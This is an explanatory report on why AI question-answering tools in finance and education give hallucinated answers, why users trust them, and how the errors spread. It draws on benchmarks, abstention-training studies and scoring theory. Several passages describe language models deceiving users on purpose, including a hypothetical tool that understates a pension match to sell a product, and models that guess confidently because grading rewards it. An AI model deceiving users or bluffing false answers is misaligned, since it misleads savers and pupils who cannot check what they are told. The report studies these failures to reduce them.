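# Hallucinated answers from AI question-answering tools in finance and education: why users trust them and how the errors spread

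## Question-answering tools, hallucinated answers and misinformation

A question-answering tool is a chatbot, search assistant, adviser or tutor that answers questions in prose using a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what text comes next. People ask these tools how much to pay into a pension, whether a gift counts as income, how to balance a chemical equation or why a war began. Some of the answers are false but read much like true ones, and these are usually called hallucinations. They are most dangerous when users cannot easily check them, and users generally ask because they do not know the answer.

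### From question to answer

Suppose Maria, who has just started a job, asks the chatbot on her pension provider's website how much of her contributions her employer will match. Software first joins her question to text she does not see, such as the operator's standing instructions. The model receives the combined text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates how likely each possible token is to come next. The software picks one of the most likely tokens and adds it to the string, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, a Scientific American article by the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater, explains that the software does not always pick the most likely token. A setting called temperature controls how readily it picks less likely ones, and this variation makes the prose sound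 less mechanical.

No step in that cycle checks the sentence against the facts, so the same procedure produces both true and false statements. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute the false ones to training and testing that reward guessing over admitting ignorance, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

Many tools add other steps. In retrieval-augmented generation, the model may write a search query, which ordinary software runs on the web or the provider's own documents. The software then pastes the results into the string. When a tool includes a calculator, the model writes the sum, and a conventional program works it out and returns the result as text. Either way, the model still predicts the sentence Maria finally reads rather than quoting the handbook or showing the calculator's output directly.

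It also matters where she asks. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT takes questions on any subject from anyone, and it may never have had access to her scheme's handbook. The tool on the provider's website is what *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) calls an organisation-backed advisor, meaning a system that an organisation offers through its own channels, or that users reasonably take to be giving information on its behalf. A school's homework tutor is another. Users have some reason to assume that somebody has checked the answers these tools give, and the organisation may have to take responsibility for them. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its website chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the same site.

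When a pension adviser or teacher puts a question to an employer's internal assistant, the client or pupil sees only what that professional passes on. Blanchard and colleagues group these internal tools with customer-facing ones, but the difference matters a lot for tracing errors. With an internal tool, a trained reader sees the answer before it reaches the person it affects, who may not know that a model wrote any of it.

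### What counts as a hallucinated answer

Suppose the current handbook of Maria's scheme sets the match at up to 5% of salary for members who apply within 60 days of joining. And suppose Daniel, who is fifteen, has a page from his history teacher about a strike at a cotton mill (also invented). After six weeks, the strikers went back to work without a pay rise because their strike fund had run out. Daniel pastes the page into a general chatbot, asks why the strike ended, and asks for a book he can cite.

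A hallucinated answer is a plausible answer containing at least one statement that is false, or that the source it should rest on does not support. Nine correct sentences do not redeem the tenth. The phrase "the source it should rest on" matters most, because nobody can apply the label before deciding what the source is. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, make this precise. Their definition needs a reference world $W$, which fixes what counts as true; a view, meaning the part of that world the model has access to; and a policy $P$ for which source wins when two conflict. An evaluator breaks the answer $y$ to a question $x$ into its separate claims $C(y)$ and marks each claim true, false or unknown. The answer is a hallucination exactly when

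$$\exists\, c \in C(y) \text{ such that } T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false},$$

where $T$ is the marking. Their opening example shows why the reference has to come first. A model receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Against the passage that is a hallucination, and against the real world it is correct.

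The wording "does not support" is slightly broader than the formula because it also covers claims marked unknown when the tool was supposed to work from a document. A pension rule that appears nowhere in the handbook is no use to Maria, even if nobody can disprove it. Liu and colleagues would also like to reserve "hallucination" for errors in the model's internal picture of the world and exclude confident bluffing that training has rewarded. Their formula does not exclude bluffs, however, because a bluffed falsehood is still a false claim. Maria cannot tell the two apart from what she sees on the screen, so this report counts bluffs as hallucinations.

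Hallucinated answers come in two forms, one harder to check than the other. If the chatbot has the handbook and still answers "up to 8%", the answer contradicts a supplied document, and anyone with the page can find the mistake in a minute. If it adds that the state pays every new joiner a £300 credit, and no such credit exists, it has invented a fact about the world, and there is no page to check it against. Researchers call the first kind intrinsic and the second extrinsic, although they do not all divide the two in the same way. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines an extrinsic hallucination as one that does not fit the model's training data, and gives the example of a description of a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist.

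Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, further divide errors about the world into two kinds. A model can get a fact about a real thing wrong, as when it names Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia, or it can fabricate something that doesn't exist, as when it names the first traveller to Mars. If Daniel cites a book that nobody wrote, his reference is also a fabrication.

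An answer can also be false even when it follows its source document faithfully. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) describes how Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact.

The term "hallucination" is disputed. NIST, the US standards agency, prefers "confabulation" in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) and notes the complaint that "hallucination" attributes human characteristics to software. Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue for "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk that is indifferent to truth, partly because "hallucination" lets builders and users blame the program. Liu and colleagues reply that "hallucination" is too entrenched to replace.

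### Four neighbours

Other unsatisfactory answers resemble hallucinations and call for different remedies.

An outdated answer was once correct, and Bang and colleagues don't count it as a hallucination if it agrees with the model's training data. In their example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked about the latest Summer Olympics and names Tokyo, although Paris has since held the Games. Under Liu and colleagues' scheme, this answer would be a hallucination if the reference is the world as it is today. Separating outdated answers from invented ones is useful in practice because outdated answers can be fixed with newer documents, while invented ones call for abstention, that is, declining to answer. However, if the current handbook is in the model's input and the answer still gives last year's figure, the answer contradicts its source and counts as hallucinated.

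An incomplete answer contains only true statements but omits something that would change what the reader does. Unsuitable advice may be accurate and complete but still wrong for the person asking.

A deliberate falsehood requires a motive. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) measures hallucination as how often a model fails to give the truth when simply asked, and lying as how often it fails when its instructions supply a reason to mislead, such as the role of a salesperson who must sell by any means. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by a model as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model "itself considers false". Deception in this sense is hard to establish from a transcript, and a user looking at one wrong answer has almost no way to detect it.

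| Kind of answer | Maria asks how much her employer will match | Daniel asks why the strike ended and what to cite |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated: contradicts the supplied document | "Up to 8% of salary." | "The owners granted the pay rise." |
| Hallucinated: invents a fact about the world | "The state also adds a £300 new joiner's credit." | The title of a book that nobody wrote |
| Outdated | "Up to 4%", last year's figure, from a tool without the current handbook | A link to a town archive that closed last year |
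| Incomplete | "Up to 5%", with no mention of the 60-day deadline | "They went back after six weeks", with no mention of the empty strike fund |
| Unsuitable | "Pay in the full 5%", to someone with expensive card debt and no savings | A sound university-level essay, for a one-paragraph exercise |
| Deliberate falsehood | "Up to 2%", because the provider has instructed the tool to understate the match and sell a top-up plan | "The owners granted the rise", because the mill's successor company runs the tool and wants it remembered that way |

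Daniel would read the same sentence about the owners in the first and last rows, and he cannot see its cause, which is the only difference between the two.

### Trust, skepticism, verification and reliance

Trust is the attitude that a tool is competent and dependable. Reliance is the behaviour of letting its answers affect what one decides, writes or learns. The distinction comes from Lee and See's work on automation. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) applies it to language models and adds that designers should aim for appropriate reliance rather than maximum trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) likewise treats trust as a broad impression of a system and reliance as a case-by-case decision. Overreliance means relying on answers that are wrong.

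Blanchard and colleagues put two further steps before reliance. Skepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or needs checking. Verification is checking it against another source. They distinguish attempted from successful verification because a person can check an answer and still miss the error.

These do not always occur together in practice. Daniel thinks chatbots make things up, so he is skeptical and has little trust in them. He types the book's title into a search engine, finds a real book with a similar name, and takes that as confirmation. He has tried to verify the answer and failed, and he relies on it when he puts the invented title in his bibliography. Maria trusts her provider's tool completely. She reads "up to 8%" and means to raise her contribution, but never does. Because she does not rely on the answer, the error costs her nothing.

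Daniel's pattern also appears among real students. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students in computer science while they compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems. The students trusted teaching assistants more than AI but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. One called AI "terrible at math" but used it anyway: "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." Eight people describing their own habits cannot show how common it is to rely on AI without trusting it, but they do show that it happens, so a survey of trust is a poor substitute for measuring reliance.

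Verification is just as easy to mismeasure. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 368,644 replies that users of ChatGPT and similar assistants wrote after a checkable answer. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these replies. But that figure counts "Are you sure?" as checking, even though the question goes back to the system that made the claim. Users who wrote some of the other 71.3% may have checked the answer elsewhere, which a transcript would not record.

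### When a private error becomes misinformation

If Maria believes the 8% and tells nobody, the error stays private. An error becomes misinformation when someone passes it on without intending to deceive, for example when Maria mentions the figure to a colleague or Daniel copies the invented book into his group's slides. An adviser who unknowingly repeats an internal assistant's mistake to a client is also spreading misinformation. If Daniel discovers that the book does not exist but leaves it in to impress the teacher, the same slide becomes disinformation because he now intends to deceive.

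Shao defines misinformation more broadly, as any content that contradicts the best available evidence. By that definition, a hallucinated answer is misinformation as soon as it appears on the screen. The narrower definition is useful because it marks the point when the error can reach people who never asked the question. The University of Edinburgh's guidance on AI accuracy places a duty at the same point by making users responsible for checking the outputs they share.

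People can also pick up the same error without passing it to one another, which is called a shared error. If the provider's tool separately gives 500 new employees the same wrong figure of 8%, all 500 may believe it.

### The argument in four premises

The worry about hallucinated answers in finance and education rests on four premises.

1. Question-answering tools give false answers.
2. Users cannot tell which answers are false.
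3. Users act on the false answers or repeat them.
4. Nobody downstream catches the error.

If all four hold, false statements end up in pension choices, school essays and the beliefs of people who have never used a chatbot. NIST similarly describes the risk that users believe false content, often because of its confident tone, and then act on it or promote it.

Each premise is a matter of degree, and the degrees multiply. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a tool gives 1,000 answers and 50 are false. Users fail to notice 40 of those and act on 20, and someone later catches 2, so 18 errors get through. Halving the share that survives any one stage would cut the total to nine, so a remedy can work at whichever stage is easiest to fix. This arithmetic slightly overstates the effect of remedies, because an error that one reader misses is probably plausible enough for the next to miss too.

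A very low error rate would refute the premise that tools give false answers, provided it was measured on the questions savers and pupils really ask and compared with the error rate of whatever they would have consulted instead. This is plausible for some subjects: Shao cites a test in which only 0.6% of ChatGPT's academic references were hallucinated, on scientific topics with a broad consensus.

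To refute the claim that users cannot tell true answers from false ones, an experimenter would have to show people both and find that they accept the true ones and reject the false. Showing that people distrust chatbots would not be enough, because someone who doubts every answer equally cannot tell them apart either. The answers often give users little evidence for judging whether they are true. Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of the answers they examined invoked research, reports, experts or some other outside authority, while 1.33% included a written-out web address.

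Evidence against the third premise would have to show that people who received a false answer went on to save, invest or write much as they would have without it. Blanchard and colleagues found that nearly every study in their review measures reliance in some form. Most of those studies use related tasks, such as quizzes or simulated advice, and direct studies of the tools that organisations offer remain rare.

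The last premise would be wrong if payroll staff, advisers, teachers and editors corrected most false answers in time. Researchers could test this by tracking what happens to a sample of false answers. Publicly known cases cannot settle the question because they include only errors that somebody noticed. This limitation applies to a database cited by Blanchard and colleagues, which listed 1,434 legal cases involving hallucinated material by May 2026.

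## Why language models guess instead of saying they do not know

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues attribute language models' false answers to both stages of training. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text, which creates a tendency to make things up. Post-training, which turns the model into a usable assistant, ought to remove that tendency. They argue that it does so only partly because the industry's tests give points for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know". They published this argument in September 2025, and the revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), adds experiments.

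### Is this statement valid?

Kalai and colleagues show that a language model will produce errors even if every document it is trained on is true. They expect real error rates to be higher because real training documents contain mistakes.

The claim is about models that do well at pretraining, which is the task of matching the probabilities of text in general. A program that always outputs "I don't know", or one that only recites its training documents, never errs but fails at this task.

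Divide all plausible statements into the valid ones, $V$, and the errors, $E$. Now set a test in which half the items are true statements drawn from the training text and half are errors drawn at random, and the question each time is whether the statement is valid. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns every statement a probability. Count a probability above $1/|E|$ as a "yes" and anything else as a "no". If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of items misjudged this way ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates an error when it writes, then

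$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta .$$

A model can get test items wrong in two ways, and both are linked to generating false statements. If it gives a false statement a high probability, it gets that item wrong and also generates the statement with that same high probability. If it gives true statements too little probability, the link to generating false ones is less direct. A well-calibrated model still assigns roughly the right total probability to its low-probability statements, so the probability missing from the true ones goes to false ones. The factor of 2 appears because true statements and errors each make up only half the test.

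The bound is informative only when the two subtracted terms are small enough. The first is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with birthdays, where 364 dates are wrong. The second, $\delta$, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probability the model gives to its high-probability statements and how often those statements occur in the training text. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero because a miscalibrated model could improve its predictions just by rescaling some probabilities.

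Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model misjudges 20% of test items about birthdays and that $\delta$ is 0.01. Each question has 364 wrong replies and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". The model must give a wrong birthday at least $0.40 - 0.005 - 0.01$, or about 38%, of the time. For a yes-or-no question, which has only one wrong answer, the same formula sets no minimum error rate.

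### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn to tell good spelling from bad because spelling, unlike birthdays, follows patterns. In OpenAI's plain-language summary of the work, Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to sorting photographs of pets. An algorithm can learn to separate cats from dogs, but no algorithm can learn to determine a pet's birthday from its photograph.

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a pretrained model's error rate should be at least about as high as the share of training examples that are the only mention of a fact. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

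Alan Turing showed that the share of items that appear only once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be one the sample never contained. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appeared only once, then about a fifth of future questions will concern people whose birthdays never appeared, and a calibrated model supplies a date anyway. This argument doesn't depend on the model forgetting the facts that appeared once, which it may have memorised perfectly.

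"At least 20%" is a rounded version. With $N$ training examples and a singleton rate (the share of facts seen once) of $\text{sr}$, the theorem in Kalai and colleagues guarantees, with 99% probability,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta ,$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. For 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the 20% becomes about 18%. For one million examples it drops to about 8%, so the guarantee is only strong for very large collections of text.

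Fabricated references fit this account badly. Books and articles are mentioned many times, on publishers' pages, in CVs and in other people's bibliographies, so few of them should be singletons (facts that appear only once in the training data). Yet models are notorious for fabricating them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less well than databases do. That may well be right, but it explains the fabrications after the fact, and the singleton theorem did not predict them.

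The theorems also cover only the pretrained model, which hardly anybody uses for questions about things like pensions. Kalai and colleagues dispute the conclusion, drawn by several writers, that hallucination is inevitable in any language model. Their counterexample is a program with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, which never hallucinates because it outputs "I don't know" to everything else. This disproves the claim, but such a program would be useless for most of what people ask. Other theoretical work that they cite finds that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data either produces some invalid output or cannot produce some valid output. A tool can therefore avoid hallucination, but it will answer fewer questions.

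### Which questions about money and schoolwork are risky

The theory predicts which of Maria's and Daniel's questions are more likely to produce errors, even before anyone has measured an error rate. Models should make few errors on facts that thousands of pages repeat, such as what compound interest is or the chemical symbol for gold. They should make more on Maria's employer's match, which appears in one scheme's handbook that the model may never have seen. The match is also an exact percentage, so a guess will seldom be right, whereas a guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time by luck.

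The singleton theorem does not cover recent rule changes, because it assumes that the training text is still true when a user asks the question. If a government raises a contribution limit after the training data end, thousands of pages in the data still give the old limit and none give the new one. Repetition in the training data reduces errors on stable facts, but in this case it makes the model more likely to give the outdated figure.

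Daniel asked for a book about a single mill strike, which is a rare subject, and language models are also weak at giving references. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different wrong title and a wrong year.

Calculated figures can also be wrong because the model represents the problem badly. When asked in ten trials how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. It receives the word as a few tokens, not as letters. A related model trained to reason step by step spelled the word out first and counted correctly, so this kind of error is not caused by rarity, and better methods can fix it.

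### Why a guess scores better than an honest blank

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer, but according to Kalai and colleagues, developers' scoring methods discourage this. Most benchmarks (the standard tests on which developers compare models) award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". For example, a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth probably gives less credit for this than for a fair answer that contains an error.

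Kalai and colleagues report results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer GPT-5 thinking mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard that shows only accuracy ranks o4-mini higher, even though it gave almost three times as many false answers.

Their remedy is a penalty for errors, set by a confidence threshold $t$. A correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0, and an error costs $t/(1-t)$. A model with probability $q$ of being right can then expect

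$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

from answering, which is above zero exactly when $q$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.75$ an error costs 3 points, and answering pays only for a model that is more than 75% likely to be right.

Two hypothetical models are given 100 questions. The first answers all of them and gets 70 right and 30 wrong. The second answers 65, gets 62 right and 3 wrong, and abstains on the other 35. The first model has higher accuracy, 70% to 62%. But if a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 3, the first model scores $70 - 90 = -20$ and the second scores $62 - 9 = 53$.

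The second model would win even with a milder penalty. The first model gives 35 more answers, which add 8 right ones and 27 wrong ones. About 23% of the extra answers are right, so the second model comes out ahead at any threshold above 0.23. Someone choosing a homework tutor by accuracy would still pick the first model, even though most of its extra answers are wrong.

Several national exams have already used penalties for wrong answers. The new part of the proposal is to state the penalty in each question, so that a model can adjust its caution to the stakes, and to do this in mainstream benchmarks rather than in separate hallucination tests that few people look at. Kalai and colleagues report that the two small models took SimpleQA again with an instruction to make a best guess whenever unsure. The cautious model's earlier low score turned out to be mostly due to its caution. With the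 instruction, its abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5% and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%.

They also tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice, compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard cut errors but lowered accuracy for all four models, in Gemini's case from 71% to 61%, so a developer trying to climb a leaderboard would drop it. When the question stated the penalty for a wrong answer, the safeguard raised all four models' scores at every penalty. Without it, the models were badly overconfident even when told the penalty. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than a program that always abstained would have scored.

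Kalai and colleagues argue that better models and web search will not eliminate guessing, because some questions have no findable answer and right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search comes back empty. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) also faults right-or-wrong rewards, in this case for models that search before they answer. It adds a reward for abstaining because a right-or-wrong reward gives the model no guidance on when to abstain.

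A more serious difficulty is that real users do not state how confident a tool must be before it answers. Someone asking for a figure will not add that a wrong answer loses three points. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that sorting answers into right, wrong and abstained leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess". An operator could put a confidence threshold in the tool's standing instructions, but somebody would have to choose it, and it should surely be higher for a pension figure than for a practice quiz.

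### The balance between answering and abstaining inside a model

Grading may explain why developers end up with models that guess. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens inside a model when it guesses, using ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and 3,000 questions from three datasets. Some questions were unanswerable because nobody knows the answer, the accompanying passage lacks it, or the dataset's creators had removed a document needed to work it out. Just before each model wrote its first word, the team compared its score for the most likely word to begin an answer with its score for the most likely word to begin a phrase like "I don't know". In 97.6% of cases, the higher score matched what the model went on to do.

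The difference was usually smaller for unanswerable questions, so the models had some information about what they could not answer. But the balance still favoured answering on 27% of those questions, ranging from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model. The researchers traced the decision to a small group of components, typically about 5% of the total. Those that favour answering are mostly in the earlier layers. Those that favour abstaining act mostly near the end and are often too weak to reverse the support for answering that has already built up.

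Turning up the abstaining components is a crude fix. It cut unsupported answers from about 30% to 20% but raised needless abstentions from 32% to 42%. A small classifier trained on the components' activity worked better. It chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the model did on its own, and it cut needless abstentions from 32% to 13%.

Nguyen and colleagues call this a failure of control rather than of knowledge. It fits the idea that training has rewarded answering, though the experiment doesn't show that grading caused it. They also leave out false answers to questions that have an answer, such as Maria's.

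### Training models to abstain

If models guess because training rewards it, changing the rewards should teach them to abstain. Researchers have tested this with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the better-scoring kinds more likely. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on general-knowledge questions under several reward schemes. The first three columns of numbers in the table are their percentages, and the last two apply the penalty rule to them.

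| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only an instruction to abstain when unsure | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 | −16.6 | −127.2 |
| 1 for right, 0 for anything else | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 12.6 | −74.8 |
| 1 for right, 0 for abstaining, −1 for wrong | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | 23.4 | 0.4 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 26.0 | −7.4 |

The right-or-wrong reward eliminated abstention early in training. This is the most direct evidence for the mechanism that Kalai and colleagues propose, but it concerns only rewards in training. Their claim that leaderboards also push developers toward models that guess is plausible but untested. Developers have good reasons to use the right-or-wrong reward, because it also produced the most right answers and fewer wrong answers than no training at all.

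Penalising errors made the model abstain too often. Early in training, many batches of answers to a question contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining always scores best and the model stops trying before it has learned what it could get right. KARL avoids this by training in two stages. In the first, some questions use a plain right-or-wrong reward, which scores wrong answers and abstentions both as 0, so a batch containing only these does not push the model towards abstaining. In the second, every question uses KARL's own reward, which rewards abstention when none of the model's sampled answers is correct and penalises it otherwise. Gao and colleagues report that KARL reduces hallucinations with no loss of accuracy, which is true on these questions when it is compared with the untrained model. Compared with the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards, however, KARL's share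 of right answers is 13.6 points lower and its share of wrong answers is 27 points lower. At a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, the simpler method of penalising errors scores higher than KARL, but only slightly higher than never answering.

Rewarding a model for saying "I don't know" can also greatly reduce its right answers. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained Qwen-3-4B on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.3 for "I don't know". Wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, but right answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48.0%, so the model lost nearly one right answer for each wrong one it avoided. Under the same rewards, a smaller model, Granite-3.3-2B, abstained on every question. The test set had only about 100 questions, which makes the exact percentages uncertain but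 doesn't cast doubt on the smaller model's collapse into total abstention.

Each of these schemes builds in a fixed level of caution, while the proposal from Kalai and colleagues needs a model that follows whatever threshold is set in the question. An earlier attempt to train one had failed, and some researchers argued that a single small model could not follow every threshold. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, instead traced the failure to the usual training method, which divides rewards by their spread within each batch of answers. In a batch that contains only wrong answers and abstentions, a wrong answer therefore counts equally against the model whether the penalty is 1 or 9, and the threshold has almost no effect on what the model learns.

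They removed the division and kept the largest penalties from outweighing the rest. Their 4-billion-parameter Qwen model then responded to the stated target. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, abstentions rose from about 19% to 49% across eight benchmarks, and accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Over all questions, that means wrong answers fell from roughly 26% to 10% and correct answers from 55% to 41%. Because accuracy reached only 81% at the 90% target, a provider that set that target and advertised 90% reliability would be misleading its customers.

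### How often the newest models abstain

These experiments used small models. For the large models behind commercial tools, the best current evidence comes from a benchmark of factual recall in fields including business, law, health and the humanities. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark, whose net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This amounts to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer and none for abstaining. When the testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark that November, even the best models scored only slightly above zero.

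The top score on the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, is 54. The company removed questions that had become easy for models, which lowered most scores, so comparing scores across versions probably understates the progress.

The leading models reach their scores in very different ways. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, which implies that it got about 22% of questions wrong and left only 10% unanswered or partly answered. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, and its published rates imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and left 37% unanswered or partly answered. When Gemini 4 Carbon doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer about one time in nine, compared with about two times in three for Fable 5.1. A leading model can therefore abstain often, but this is not yet the norm.

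A pension provider that chose its model by accuracy would pick Fable 5.1. With 3 points deducted for each error, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2.

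## Wrong answers about money: how often and of what kind

AA-Omniscience covers many fields at once, so its scores are a poor guide to how a model would handle a tax question. Kang and Liu (2023) ran an early test on finance alone in *Deficiency of Large Language Models in Finance*. GPT-4, the strongest model they tried, correctly expanded 82.5% of 192 financial acronyms, though it read "TIF" as "Time in Force" when the expected answer was "Tax Increment Financing". It declined to answer 42.3% of the questions about which company a stock symbol belonged to and got 90.4% of the rest right, so it identified about 52% of the companies. It declined every question about historical share prices. Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model, answered all of the price questions but never gave the exact price.

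Savers want to know whether they can take money out of a pension early or what happens to a student loan when they move abroad, and a good answer to either question combines several rules, figures and deadlines. Few of them need a chatbot to expand an acronym.

### Saturn's test of 18 models

Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026) is a large test of AI models on questions like these. The British company put 121 questions about debt, mortgages, pensions, inheritance tax and other subjects to 18 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. It asked each question five times, because a model's answers to the same question can vary, and collected more than 10,000 answers.

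Saturn also sells AI software to financial advice firms, and it gains if consumers come to distrust general chatbots. Chen (2026), in *Your AI Advisor Is Wrong 57% of the Time*, adds that the company has been pressing the UK's financial regulator to regulate AI-generated advice. Chen describes the findings as corroborated by more than a dozen other outlets, but repeating one company's figures is not the same as checking them. Saturn's commercial interest doesn't make the figures wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at the questions and the marking, both of which Saturn chose.

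The models failed 57% of the time on average. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) gives the fullest breakdown and notes that this average covers only 17 of the models, because Saturn left out one that its developer had retired. The failure rate was 88% on hard questions, which combined interacting tax rules with precise figures. *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (Professional Adviser, 2026) reports that some models failed 99% of these. The models still failed 46% of the time on the easiest questions, which covered general financial knowledge and needed no calculation.

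Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. The worst free model, Claude Haiku 4.5, failed 82% of the time, and the best, ChatGPT-5.6 Luna, 56%. The best model overall, the paid Claude Opus 5 in its reasoning mode, failed 39% of all questions and 67% of the hard ones. People who cannot afford an adviser are probably the least likely to pay for a chatbot, so they get the less accurate answers.

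The overall figure of 57% depends on the mix of models and questions. The free and paid averages imply that about ten of the 17 models were free. More paid models would have lowered the figure, and more hard questions would have raised it. The test is also less precise than a total of 10,000 answers might suggest, because they cover only 121 questions. If a model tends to get a given question consistently right or consistently wrong, a different set of 121 could easily move its score by eight or nine points.

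The marking matters even more, because an answer passed only if it contained every figure, rule, warning and deadline on Saturn's list for that question. If an answer must satisfy $n$ requirements and a model meets each one independently with probability $p$, the answer passes with probability $p^n$. With ten requirements and a 95% chance of meeting each (both numbers are invented), the model passes about 60% of the time. In practice, errors tend to occur together, so the penalty for long lists is somewhat smaller.

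This probably explains the surprising result on easy questions. It is more likely that 2026 models explain the subject correctly but leave out one of the required warnings than that they get basic, widely repeated financial facts wrong nearly half the time.

Strict, all-or-nothing marking can be justified. If Maria's chatbot leaves out the 60-day deadline, she may lose her employer's money as surely as if it had invented a rule. A provider might therefore use this standard to decide whether to release a tool, but it cannot measure how often the tool's statements are false.

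### How much of the 57% is hallucination

Randall gives the share of failures that fall into each of four types. Multiplying each share by 57% gives a rough share of all answers, if both sets of figures cover the same 17 models.

| Type of failure | Share of failures | Approximate share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete in a way that no other category covers | 37.1% | 21.1% |
| Leaves out a required figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | 10.5% |
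| Fabricated rule | 6.1% | 3.5% |
| Out-of-date guidance | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Everything else | 36.1% | 20.6% |

More than half of the failures were omissions. Only about one answer in 29 contained a fabricated rule, so saying that AI "hallucinates" in 57% of answers about money would overstate the rate of fabrication about sixteenfold.

However, 3.5% understates the hallucination rate, because a false statement about a real rule is also a hallucination. Chen describes a Gemini model that told a borrower a mortgage payment holiday would not affect their credit score, when it can. The model didn't make up a rule, so its error presumably belongs in the last row, with calculation mistakes and missing risk warnings. If every failure in that row contained a false statement, the hallucination rate would be about 24%. The true rate is probably between 3.5% and 24%, assuming the incomplete answers contained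 nothing false.

Chen reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave pension advice that could have led to a £17,500 charge from HMRC, the UK tax authority. In another case, a Claude model invented a student loan exemption for graduates who move abroad. A graduate who believed it might stop repaying and face penalties. Fabricated rules are rare in Saturn's results, but this one would be expensive to follow. An average failure rate gives it the same weight as a missing warning.

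### Reading annual reports

Jan Spörer, a doctoral student at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland, built Financial Touchstone, a test that asks standard questions about companies, such as their total revenue, cash flows or legal form. The answer is always in the company's annual report. The first round covered 11 models and 2,878 questions. According to the University of St. Gallen's *New Benchmark shows* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 91.6% right and hallucinated in 3.2% of its answers, while people doing the same task got 82.8% right.

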